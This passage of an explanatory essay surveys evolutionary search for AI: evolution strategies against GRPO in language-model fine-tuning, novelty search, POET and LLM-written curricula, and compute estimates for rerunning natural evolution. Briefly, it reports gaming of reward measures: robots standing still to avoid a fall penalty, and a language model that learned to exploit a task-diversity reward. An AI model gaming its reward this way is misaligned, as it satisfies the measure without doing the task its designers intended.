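Evolution did about as well or better the second time, but GRPO did far better than it had the first time. Much of evolution's original lead therefore probably came from a weak baseline. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026), using a newer model with 4 billion weights, again found evolution ahead on all four tasks after 300 steps, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. It seems that the two methods are close and that their ranking depends on the model and the settings.

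Evolution and GRPO seem to improve a model in different ways. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared them using the same amount of computation. GRPO gained more on average when the model had one attempt at each question, while evolution gained more when it had 16 or 32 attempts and one correct answer was enough. In 15 of 18 comparisons, training with GRPO on school mathematics problems left models worse than they had started at both 16 and 32 attempts. GRPO tends to concentrate a model on fewer kinds of answer, while evolution preserved more variety.

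Researchers also disagree about whether evolution damages older skills. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. Under evolution, the score fell to about 10% below its best and kept falling after Countdown performance had levelled off, but it stayed stable under GRPO. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in turn. Evolution reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it slightly. But evolution improved the model's ability to follow instructions, which GRPO reduced.

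Ba and colleagues found that models mostly kept their other abilities under suitable settings, and blamed the earlier losses on overfitting to small training sets. Both earlier studies used only 200 examples per task. But models trained with GRPO on the same 200 examples lost less general knowledge, so small training sets can't be the whole explanation.

Another obstacle is that large populations run very slowly when every mutant has its own full set of nudges. Sarkar and colleagues addressed this with EGGROLL, a method that builds the nudge to each weight matrix by multiplying two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this can replace 16.8 million random numbers with 8,192. The mutants can then share most of the computation, which made training with large populations about a hundred times faster. The sum of many such simple nudges can still change the matrix in every direction.

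Little accuracy seems to be lost. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that the simplest nudges add only 0.098% to the sampling variance at a width of 4,096, under a simplified model of the score. They also devised a version that needs one evaluation per nudge instead of two and did better in 11 of 14 tests on models of up to 14 billion weights. Sarkar and colleagues had raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 13% to 30%.

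Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies "may be a necessary ingredient for superintelligence", because the method doesn't need people to guide each step of the reasoning. This does not follow, since GRPO can also learn from final answers alone.

### Why thirty mutants can be enough

With 7 billion weights and 30 mutants, the formula gives about 15,000 units of irrelevant movement for every useful one. Hoy and colleagues confirmed that the weights move this way. If nearly all the movement is a random walk, the squared distance travelled after T steps should be α²dT/N, where α is the step size. With their settings, this predicts a distance of about 87 after 100 steps, and they measured 87.3. GRPO moved the same model by only 1.0.

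The noise is real, but it does little harm. An early clue to why came from Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They found that adjusting a trained language model in a small number of dimensions can work as well as adjusting all of its weights. This suggests that few directions matter for a new task. For evolution to work, the model must also tolerate large movements in the other directions.

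Dailey and colleagues express this as a balance between progress and damage. In their model, the expected improvement from one step is roughly

gain from the slope − (α²/2N) × total curvature

The total curvature measures how sharply the score bends downwards, added up over all directions, so even billions of flat directions add nothing to it. Suppose the slope adds 1 point per step and the curvature subtracts 3 points divided by the number of mutants. On average, a step then loses 2 points with one mutant, breaks even with 3, gains 0.9 with 30 and gains 0.99 with 300. Beyond a certain size, a larger population brings almost no benefit. In tests on a 7-billion-weight model learning small Sudoku puzzles, the improvement levelled off at about 30 mutants.

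For most of the run in the same experiments, almost every mutant scored worse than its parent, yet the parent kept improving. The one-parent algorithm from the bit-string example would have rejected nearly all of these mutants and stopped. Evolution strategies can use them because random nudges in billions of dimensions have almost exactly the same length, so curvature lowers all the scores by a similar amount and the remaining differences still reflect the slope. Smaller mutations produced more mutants that beat the parent, but training was slower because measurement noise hid the differences between their scores. Stepping towards the single best mutant also worked less well than averaging all 30. The method is therefore closer to noisy gradient descent than to survival of the fittest.

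*Hyper-ES* (2026) calls direct evolution "ineffective and unstable" in large language models, because a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any useful one. It therefore searches only combinations of a few directions in which the error falls. The geometry is correct, but the Sudoku results show that evolution can still make progress if the irrelevant directions are flat.

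Very small populations can also fail because of the conversion to z-scores. With two mutants, the z-scores are always +1 and −1, so a tiny difference counts as much as a large one. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that turning off the conversion prevented some runs from collapsing. Ba and colleagues call the conversion a key ingredient, but they used 32 mutants, where it preserves much more information. They also found that larger models need smaller populations.

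In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) proposed a simpler explanation, that improved versions of a large trained model are common among those with slightly different weights. They made small random changes to the weights, kept the 50 best mutants and combined their answers by vote. With equal training computation, this mostly matched PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies, although each answer then took 50 times as much computation to produce. The share of changes that helped also rose with the size of the model.

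Much of this gain seems to come from the voting. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the results in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, then matched or beat them on most reasoning tasks by adding a random bias to the model's output and leaving its weights unchanged. Luck also affects which mutants are selected. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test of the 20 best of 300 mutants on new mathematics questions. On average, only a fifth still beat the original model, and for 6 of 18 models none did. Useful mutants exist near some trained models, but they are rarer than the first results suggested.

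All of these language models had already been trained by gradient descent on enormous amounts of text, so small changes to their weights could help. This head start is not always essential. Dailey and colleagues also trained a small image classifier from random weights with only 16 mutants, but it had 60,000 weights and the easy task of recognizing handwritten digits.

Sarkar and colleagues came closer to a test on language by using evolutionary search to train a small model from scratch to predict text one character at a time. The model had whole-number weights, which ordinary gradient descent can't adjust directly. They tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576, and a population of two did much worse than large ones. The best result was 3.40 bits of error per character, compared with 3.58 for a different type of network trained by gradient descent. But that baseline used a basic form of gradient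 descent that developers seldom choose for such networks, and the largest evolutionary run took about 180 times as much processor time.

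## Choosing what to select for: targets, novelty and generated environments

Every search described so far used a score that somebody had chosen. Nobody has a good score for general intelligence, and Clune doubts that having one would help much. He borrows an example from Stanley and Joel Lehman of trying to breed human-level intelligence by giving bacteria IQ tests and keeping the best performers. All the bacteria score zero, and so do their descendants until one of them is about as intelligent as a human child. Until then, as in the bit-string example, the scores can't guide the search.

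A score can also be deceptive and lead the search into a dead end, like the bit-string score that counted wrong bits. Clune considers this the worse of the two problems. He points out that nobody would have invented the microwave oven by paying engineers for devices that heated food faster and faster, because the technology came from radar. But he accepts that selecting directly for a target can work when the learner is already close to it.

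### Rewarding the steps on the way

The simplest remedy is to reward easier achievements that lead towards the target. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) using Avida, a virtual world of small programs that copy themselves, make copying errors and compete for processing time. Each population started with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, which could copy themselves but do nothing else useful.

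A program received extra processing time, and so copied itself faster, if it performed a logic function on 32-bit numbers with every bit correct. The hardest of the nine functions, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever its two inputs agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction was NAND, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five NANDs, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. The reward multiplied a program's speed by 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of NANDs the function needs, so the multiplier ranged from 2 for the simplest functions to 32 for EQU.

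| Functions that earned a reward | Runs in which EQU evolved |
|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU each tested about 21 million different programs, compared with 12 million when every function was rewarded. Their failure was therefore not due to a lack of trials.

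Even with the intermediate rewards, fitness did not rise steadily. In the run the researchers studied most closely, the mutation just before EQU appeared had disabled NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When they reversed that mutation in the first program able to perform EQU, the program could no longer perform it. Three of the 23 successful runs depended on a harmful mutation in this way, so a search that always discarded the weaker program would have blocked those routes to EQU.

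Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had rigged the experiment by choosing a function that could be built from simpler useful ones, and replied that evolutionary theory requires this. That is a good answer for biology, but an engineer who wants to evolve a mind also has to know which simpler abilities to reward. The researchers could list those abilities because all nine functions are combinations of NANDs. Nobody has such a list for human-level intelligence, although the middle row of the table suggests that a list with a few gaps might be enough.

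### Rewarding whatever is new

Novelty search does without a list. It ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, in the hope that some of the new behaviours will turn out to be useful steps. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. Each round of the search went as follows:

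1. Run each robot and record its behaviour, which here meant only the place where it stopped.
2. Compare that place with those reached by the current population and by an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their time.
3. Calculate the robot's novelty, which is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in this collection: ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. They used k = 15 and squared the distances.
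4. Add the robot to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.
5. Breed from the robots with the highest novelty.

A robot that stops in a corner where fifteen others have stopped scores about 0, while one that stops 10 units from each of its fifteen nearest neighbours scores 100. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only so that it can end the search.

For comparison, they ran the same evolutionary algorithm with a score that rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal, measured in a straight line. The harder of their two mazes had dead ends near the goal, so robots had to move away from it before they could reach it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, taking about 35,000 evaluations on average. Goal-directed search solved it in 3 runs (a later passage in the paper gives 4), and selecting parents at random solved it in 4. On the easier maze, novelty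 search and goal-directed search always succeeded, but novelty search was three times as fast. Novelty search also made a two-legged robot walk farther, averaging 4.0 metres against 2.9 for goal-directed search.

Lehman and Stanley concluded that "to achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them". The useful intermediate steps often look nothing like the goal, and the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to predict which steps will matter. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they suggested that the habit of searching for a fixed objective may limit what evolutionary computation, and even machine learning as a whole, can achieve.

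The maze result supports the narrower conclusion that straight-line distance was a poor score for that maze. Distance along the corridors would not have rewarded robots for entering dead ends, but calculating it requires solving the maze first, and nobody can do the equivalent for a really ambitious goal. Novelty search also benefited from its designers' choice to describe behaviour by the robot's final position. When they described it only by distance from the goal, so that robots in very different places could count as the same, the success rate fell to 11 in 40.

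Novelty search also depended on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, robots could keep scoring as novel by wandering off in slightly different directions, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Goal-directed search did no better, solving it in 2. The space of things a mind might do is much more like this open maze than the closed one. Lehman and Stanley warned readers not to conclude that novelty search is simply better, and noted that it does not tend to refine a solution once it finds one.

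Clune thinks selecting for novelty alone leaves out half of what happened in nature, where species diversify but members of each species also compete to be good at their way of life. He and others developed quality-diversity algorithms, which keep the best candidate of each kind, such as the fastest tall, thin robot and the fastest short, heavy one. A changed copy of one candidate can replace the best candidate of another kind if it performs better. The search can therefore replace a solution that has stopped improving with one that developed for a different purpose, much as radar technology led to the microwave oven.

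### Generating the tasks as well

All these methods keep the environment fixed, which limits what they can produce. A program that plays Go against itself always has an opponent of the right strength, but Clune points out that no amount of Go will teach it to write poetry or drive. He prefers open-ended search, which has no final target and keeps producing new challenges along with solutions to them.

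Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a small version with obstacle courses and simulated two-legged robots. It starts with one flat course and one untrained robot. A robot gains points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls, and a score of 230 at the end of the course counts as a solution. A full cycle has four stages:

1. **New courses.** Any course whose robot scores at least 200 can have offspring. The program copies the course and changes some of its settings, for example by making the stumps taller or the gaps wider.
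2. **Admission.** A robot tries each new course. The program rejects the course as too hard if the robot scores below 50 and as too easy if it scores above 300, and it gives priority to courses unlike those it has seen. When there are more than 20 courses, it drops the oldest.
3. **Training.** Each robot practises on its own course, using one step of evolution strategies with 512 mutants.
4. **Transfer.** Robots from the other courses try each course, and a visitor that does better replaces the resident.

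Transfer between courses can unexpectedly improve a robot's gait. In one run, the robot on the flat course learned to shuffle along in a crouch. A copy moved to a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, this upright robot returned to the flat course and replaced the crouching one. With further training it scored 349, while the original gait reached only 309 with the same amount of computation.

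Wang and colleagues then tried to solve POET's courses without POET. On three of the hard ones, evolution strategies starting from scratch never scored above 40. The robots learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still, because falling incurred a 100-point penalty but stopping did not. Training a robot on a series of courses that gradually approached the target often worked for the easiest third of the targets but not for the rest. POET itself solved none of the courses in its hardest category with transfer switched off.

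These comparisons favour POET somewhat, because every target was a course that POET had already generated and solved. The gradual training also received only as much computation as POET had used on the successful line of courses. POET's total should include the unsuccessful lines too, since nobody knows beforehand which line will succeed. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, and POET is not guaranteed to reach any particular course chosen in advance.

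POET is also open-ended only within narrow limits. A few numbers describe each course, so POET can produce wider gaps and rougher ground but not a door, a lake or a game of chess. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, says the original also had trouble balancing creativity and optimisation. Clune wants an encoding that can describe any possible environment, but this makes choosing among environments harder, because agents would learn nothing from most of them.

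He therefore proposes a test with two conditions. Agents trained in earlier environments should learn to do well in a new one faster than agents that start from scratch, which rules out tasks that are difficult but unrelated to anything else. The trained agents should also still have something to learn there, which rules out tasks that are trivial or impossible. POET's score limits are a rough version of the second condition. Checking the first takes a lot of compute because it requires training a new agent from scratch in every candidate environment.

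### Language models that write the tasks

Recent systems describe environments more expressively by having a language model write each one as a computer program. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) used this method, called DiCode, to train an agent on Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight down through dungeon floors. The language model is given an earlier level and the agent's success rates, then writes a new level, for instance by removing a workbench that had made the earlier one easy. DiCode chooses which levels to build on by their learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is 0 for a level the agent always wins or always loses, and peaks at 0.25 for one it wins half the time.

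After two billion steps of play, DiCode's agents had an average return of 48.6. The best alternative, ordinary training on the game itself, reached 41.6. DiCode's agents defeated two late-game enemies in 15% and 11% of games, while agents trained by the other methods never defeated either. The step count excludes the computation used by the language model, which had 235 billion weights.

Feedback was essential. When Mitsides and colleagues hid the earlier level and the agent's results from the language model, the return fell to 41.1, no better than ordinary training. When the model built on randomly chosen levels, the return fell only to 46.4, but the agent almost never succeeded against the two enemies. As in Avida, reaching a distant goal depended on first taking the right intermediate steps.

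Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, went further by using the same language model to write the tasks and to learn from them. As the designer, it writes a game or a set of simulated tools as a program, along with a hint. It then attempts the task with and without the hint, and the designer's reward depends partly on the difference:

designer's reward = average score with the hint − average score without it

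In one task the average score was 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a difference of 0.35. The difference is about zero for tasks that the model always solves and for tasks that it cannot solve even with the hint. The designer also earns a larger share of its reward for tasks that the model solves 40% to 60% of the time.

SPADE raised a 30-billion-weight model's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning from 50.2 to 58.3. Training on RLVE, a fixed collection of 400 human-written environments, raised it to 53.0. A little under a quarter of SPADE's lead over RLVE exists because training on RLVE lowered the model's scores on four of the tests. SPADE's gains were very uneven, at about one point on competition mathematics and 14 to 18 points on three kinds of reasoning puzzle that resemble its training games. Still, the model had never trained on any of the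 tests, and it improved by 5.4 points on graduate-level science questions.

In each round, the designer received passages from web pages and textbooks to build on, and most of the variety in its environments depended on them. The environments scored 0.68 on a measure of diversity where 1 means that all are completely different. Without the passages, the score was 0.04, because the designer kept writing near copies of the same few programs. This qualifies SPADE's support for Clune's proposal, since the new ideas came largely from human writing.

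Another approach is to train a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions, and let agents practise in the environment it simulates. Liu and colleagues cite work by Güzel and others (2025) that uses a world model to choose training levels. A learned world could in principle contain things that no programmer put there, but its physics can also be wrong. DiCode avoids such errors by running every level in the existing Craftax engine, so it can rearrange that game but cannot create a new kind of world.

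### No score for "interesting"

These systems mostly measure whether a task is at the right level of difficulty. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the signals that researchers use to adjust environments, including accuracy, reward, regret (how far an agent falls short of the best possible result) and curiosity. None of these signals shows whether mastering a task will help the agent learn anything further. If a coin toss decides whether the agent wins a level, its success rate p stays at 0.5, so the level gets the highest possible learnability score even though the agent learns nothing from it. Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest combining learnability with a measure of how fast the success rate changes. That measure could still favour useless tasks, such as memorising a table of random numbers, because an agent can make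 steady progress on them.

Clune's transfer condition would exclude the random table, because earlier skills do not help with it, but would allow an endless supply of slightly different obstacle courses, each of which builds on the last and still takes some practice. Rewarding variety does not solve the problem either. Lehman and Stanley noted that their search could go on forever producing more complex robots that only stopped at new points in the maze. Liu and colleagues report that when Ivison (2026) rewarded a language model for the diversity of its tasks, the model learned to exploit the measure.

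The most direct attempt is to ask a language model what people would find interesting. OMNI-EPIC (2025), by Faldor, Clune and others, generates environments as code and has a second model reject the dull ones. This second model has learned a great deal about human interests from its training text, which also helps with Clune's worry that an unguided generator might produce intelligence irrelevant to human problems. But it does not keep learning, so it has to recognise the value of unprecedented steps from what it already knows. This is difficult because a useful step may seem unrelated to the goal, as radar would have to someone who wanted a better oven, even though it led to the microwave. Clune wrote in 2019 that he had no answer to what the generator's reward should be, and in 2026 Mitsides and colleagues still listed telling useful steps from distractions as a key open challenge.

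## How much computation and luck natural evolution needed

Natural selection is the only search known to have produced a human-level mind with no earlier mind to learn from. Its value as a precedent depends on how much computation it involved and on whether it succeeded on Earth only through extraordinary luck.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued from this precedent by 1976. He compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people flew. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

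In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments from evolution. The argument from problem difficulty is that evolution, a blind process, found a workable design for a mind, so such designs cannot be extremely rare, and clever engineers should find one too, by whatever method they choose. This argument needs a further premise about how good engineers are, and the history of life provides no evidence for that premise. Someone optimistic enough about engineers could reach the same conclusion without appealing to evolution.

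The more specific argument from evolutionary algorithms holds that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat natural selection's search and get similar results, so it depends on how much computation that would take. Both arguments also assume that intelligence was not "hard" to evolve, where "hard" means needing so much luck that almost no planet with life would produce it.

### The cost of running evolution again

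A programmer could skip much of what natural selection did, such as inventing the molecules that supply cells with energy. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted only the activity of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. Scoring candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary search, and scoring a brain plausibly means running it, so they estimated how many neurons a computer would have to simulate.

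About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is a generous assumption because many have only a few thousand, they would have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Prehistoric humans hardly affect the total, since there were fewer than 10⁷ of them with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, or fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

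To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must run all these neurons a billion times faster than life:

speed needed = 10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × FLOPS per neuron

The last factor depends on how much detail the simulation includes. Multiplying the speed by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10⁷, gives the total computation.

| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed (FLOPS) | Total for the year (FLOP) |
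|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Realistic neuron divided into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom put the computing power needed at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The top figure matches their inputs, but the bottom one seems to be a mistake, because it implies that simulating a neuron takes only a thousandth of an operation per second. Correcting it to 10³⁴ strengthens their conclusion that the computing power was far out of reach. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, managed 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, even 10³⁴ FLOPS would have been 120 years away.

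Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which forecast when AI would transform the economy by comparing the computation needed to train it with various biological quantities. One of these, the evolution anchor, is the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes her calculation. She took the average ancestor to be about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and assumed that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, each performing 10,000 FLOP per second. That gives a total of 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds.

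This estimate is close to the lowest total in the table, 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, because 10²⁵ neurons at one operation per second would also perform 10²⁵ FLOPS. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since one estimate is based mostly on insects and the other on worms. Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast.

The largest training run of known size listed by the research group Epoch AI in 2026 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's language model Grok 4. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times larger. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, as they have since 2020, they would reach it in about 20 years. But much of that growth comes from higher spending, which can't keep multiplying for decades. If spending stayed flat and hardware improved at the rate Shulman and Bostrom used, reaching Cotra's figure would take about 96 years.

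An evolutionary search would need less computation if it started with a brain like that of the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, because it would have to repeat only the six million years of evolution since then. With at most 10⁷ individuals alive at once, and Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOPS for a human brain, this would take up to 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. That is still about four billion times as much as was used to train Grok 4.

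### Simulating the world as well

Sempere objects that Cotra counted only the neurons' computation. A brain's activity depends on what the animal sees and touches, so a computer would have to simulate the animal's surroundings too, just as training a program to play Go requires simulating the board as well as the player. He does not know how detailed the simulated world would have to be. He estimates that the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPS, while simulating a planet with a realistic atmosphere might be beyond any existing supercomputer.

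How much computation the simulated worlds add depends on the size of the brains and on how many animals share a world. A separate copy of Minecraft for each nematode would take 50 million times as much computation as its brain and raise Cotra's total to about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. If 50 million nematodes shared each copy, the worlds would take only as much as the brains. A separate copy for each human brain would add only 0.05% to the brain's computation.

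*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists much larger figures for simulating the whole Earth. Simulating its molecules would take about 10⁶⁰ FLOP, while an energy-based estimate by Ege Erdil is about 10⁴⁵ FLOP. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil starts from the physical minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The Earth can radiate only so much energy, which limits how much bit-erasing computation can have happened on it. This limit covers bodies and weather as well as brains, but it does not determine how much computation a digital copy would need, because a computer may need many operations to reproduce a natural process that erases no information.

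Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature. For example, testing abstract reasoning doesn't require accurately simulated weather. They also considered giving the evolving programs robot bodies instead of simulating an environment, but robots operate in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution could take millions of years.

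### What an engineer could leave out

Natural selection was not trying to produce intelligence, and much of its work did nothing towards that end. Shulman and Bostrom describe several kinds of waste that an engineer could reduce:

- Natural selection favours reproduction, and intelligence often isn't worth its cost in energy and slow growth. In a deadly environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning.
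- A great deal of selection goes into unrelated contests, such as the one between parasites and immune systems.
- The same lethal mutations keep occurring, and nothing uses the results of earlier mutations to predict which new ones will work.
- Populations get stuck on designs that no small change improves. An engineer could notice this and adjust the search or the tests.
- An animal's brain runs for its whole life, but a short test might be enough to judge its competence.

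Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation all this would save, and wrote that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The smallest figure in the table would have to fall by about 15 orders of magnitude to match Grok 4's training run, and the largest by about 25. Their range therefore runs from a search that is impossible to one that a large company could run today.

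Selecting directly for intelligence would be the most valuable way to reduce the computation needed, but also the hardest. Shulman and Bostrom propose a smooth series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests. But early candidates would all score zero, like the bacteria given IQ tests in Clune's example, and nobody knows which easier abilities would lead from bacteria to people. Natural evolution involved an enormous number of wasted trials, but it didn't require anyone to design such tests.

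### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued that the amount of computation evolution used is "just not a relevant fact" for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. A human brain uses about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Computers use energy very differently from brains, and he expected them to use computation just as differently.

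He also argues that such estimates are predictably too high. Repeating evolution is an approach for someone who has no idea how to design a mind. People rarely lose knowledge of how to build AI, so they would probably find a method that needs less computation long before they had enough to repeat evolution. They could have expected this without foreseeing gradient descent in particular.

This is a strong objection to treating 10⁴¹ FLOP as a best guess, but the figure could still serve as a rough ceiling. Shulman uses evolution this way in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, arguing that if blind search can produce something, intelligent search should need less effort, although the saving will vary from problem to problem. Such a ceiling is useful only if simulating the environment takes a manageable amount of computation and one Earth's worth of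 evolution is usually enough.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that Cotra's central date, in the 2050s, now looks too late, mainly because she underestimated how fast training methods would improve. She expected about 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. The evolution anchor did not cause the error, since keeping only the anchor based on a human brain that plans over hours or days would barely have changed the forecast. The article gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, 10,000 times Cotra's own figure.

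### Luck that nobody would notice

All these estimates of computation are for a single run. If only one Earth-like planet in a million ever produces human-level minds, a programmer would need to simulate about a million Earths to have a good chance of success. That would raise Cotra's figure to 10⁴⁷ FLOP, the highest figure that *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor* lists for this correction. Shulman and Bostrom consider a far worse case, in which intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

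People cannot rule out that intelligence rarely evolves just by observing that they exist. However rarely it evolves, every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, because planets without it have no one to notice its absence. This is called an observation selection effect. Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which some animals use to find their way. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably be living on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth is evidence against this.

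Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect. Shulman and Bostrom compare two principles using a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, find yourself in one of the first ten rooms, and have to work out the probability that the coin landed heads.

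According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone in some suitable group, such as all the people in the rooms. Before you see your room number, heads has a probability of 1/2. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, the chance was only 1 in 100. Seeing that you are in one of those ten rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101.

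Under the self-indication assumption, your own existence is also evidence for possibilities with more observers. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely. Finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms favours heads by the same factor, which brings the probability of heads back to 1/2.

| Principle | Chance of heads before seeing the room number | Chance of heads after finding it is 1 to 10 |
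|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| Self-sampling plus self-indication | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The choice greatly affects estimates of how easily intelligence evolves. If it evolves easily, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many civilisations as in the extreme case, so self-indication multiplies the odds of easy evolution over the extreme case by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Almost no biological evidence could outweigh that, so self-indication practically rules out the possibility that evolution needed extreme luck. But it doesn't favour the easiest evolution imaginable. If evolution were that easy, intelligence would usually appear early in a planet's life, and few observers would live on a planet as old as Earth with no aliens in sight.

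This is a strong conclusion to draw from our existence alone, and the same principle implies that if there is any chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, then it certainly does. Shulman and Bostrom think that people who accept such consequences can rely on the evolutionary argument, and that others need to look at the evidence from Earth. Under self-sampling, the mere existence of humans is no evidence of how hard they were to evolve. But the selection effect guarantees only one success, in one line of descent, before the planet becomes uninhabitable, so any further success and its timing are evidence of that difficulty.

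### Octopuses and crows

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from those of humans about 300 million years ago, yet a crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from those of humans about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

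Human observers would exist whether or not octopuses and crows were clever, so these animals' abilities are evidence in the same way as sonar. They suggest that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to get from the ancestral worm to complex learning and tool use. Before learning about these animals, one might reasonably have suspected a huge barrier along the way.

Evolution could still have been lucky earlier, in producing a trait that the worm passed on to all its descendants. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once. The ancestor might also have had some rare feature that made its nervous system easy to enlarge but had no visible effect for hundreds of millions of years.

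There could also be a barrier between clever animals and people. Octopus intelligence might be impossible to extend to human level, just as a chess program beats people at chess but cannot easily learn anything else. The fact that only one surviving species has reached human level may be only weak evidence that this last stage is hard, because even if it is easy, the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. Humans have taken over the role of main tool-user, and all the other hominins are extinct.

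### Timing and hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of intelligence on Earth to infer how long it usually takes to evolve. On Earth it took over four billion years, a large part of the time for which the planet can support life. Carter saw no reason why evolution should usually take about as long as a star stays suitable for life. If it usually took much less time, people should have found themselves on a younger planet. He concluded that it usually takes much longer, so most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it usually does so late.

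Carter's model divides the route to intelligence into steps that must happen in order. A step is hard if the average wait for it is longer than the time available. The economist Robin Hanson used locks to show that when every step is completed in time, the hard steps tend to take about equally long, however hard they are. Suppose someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In one typical success, the last three locks took 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. If you hear only about successes, these three locks look equally difficult, and so would a lock that takes a million years on average, because anyone who spent much longer on one of them ran out of time.

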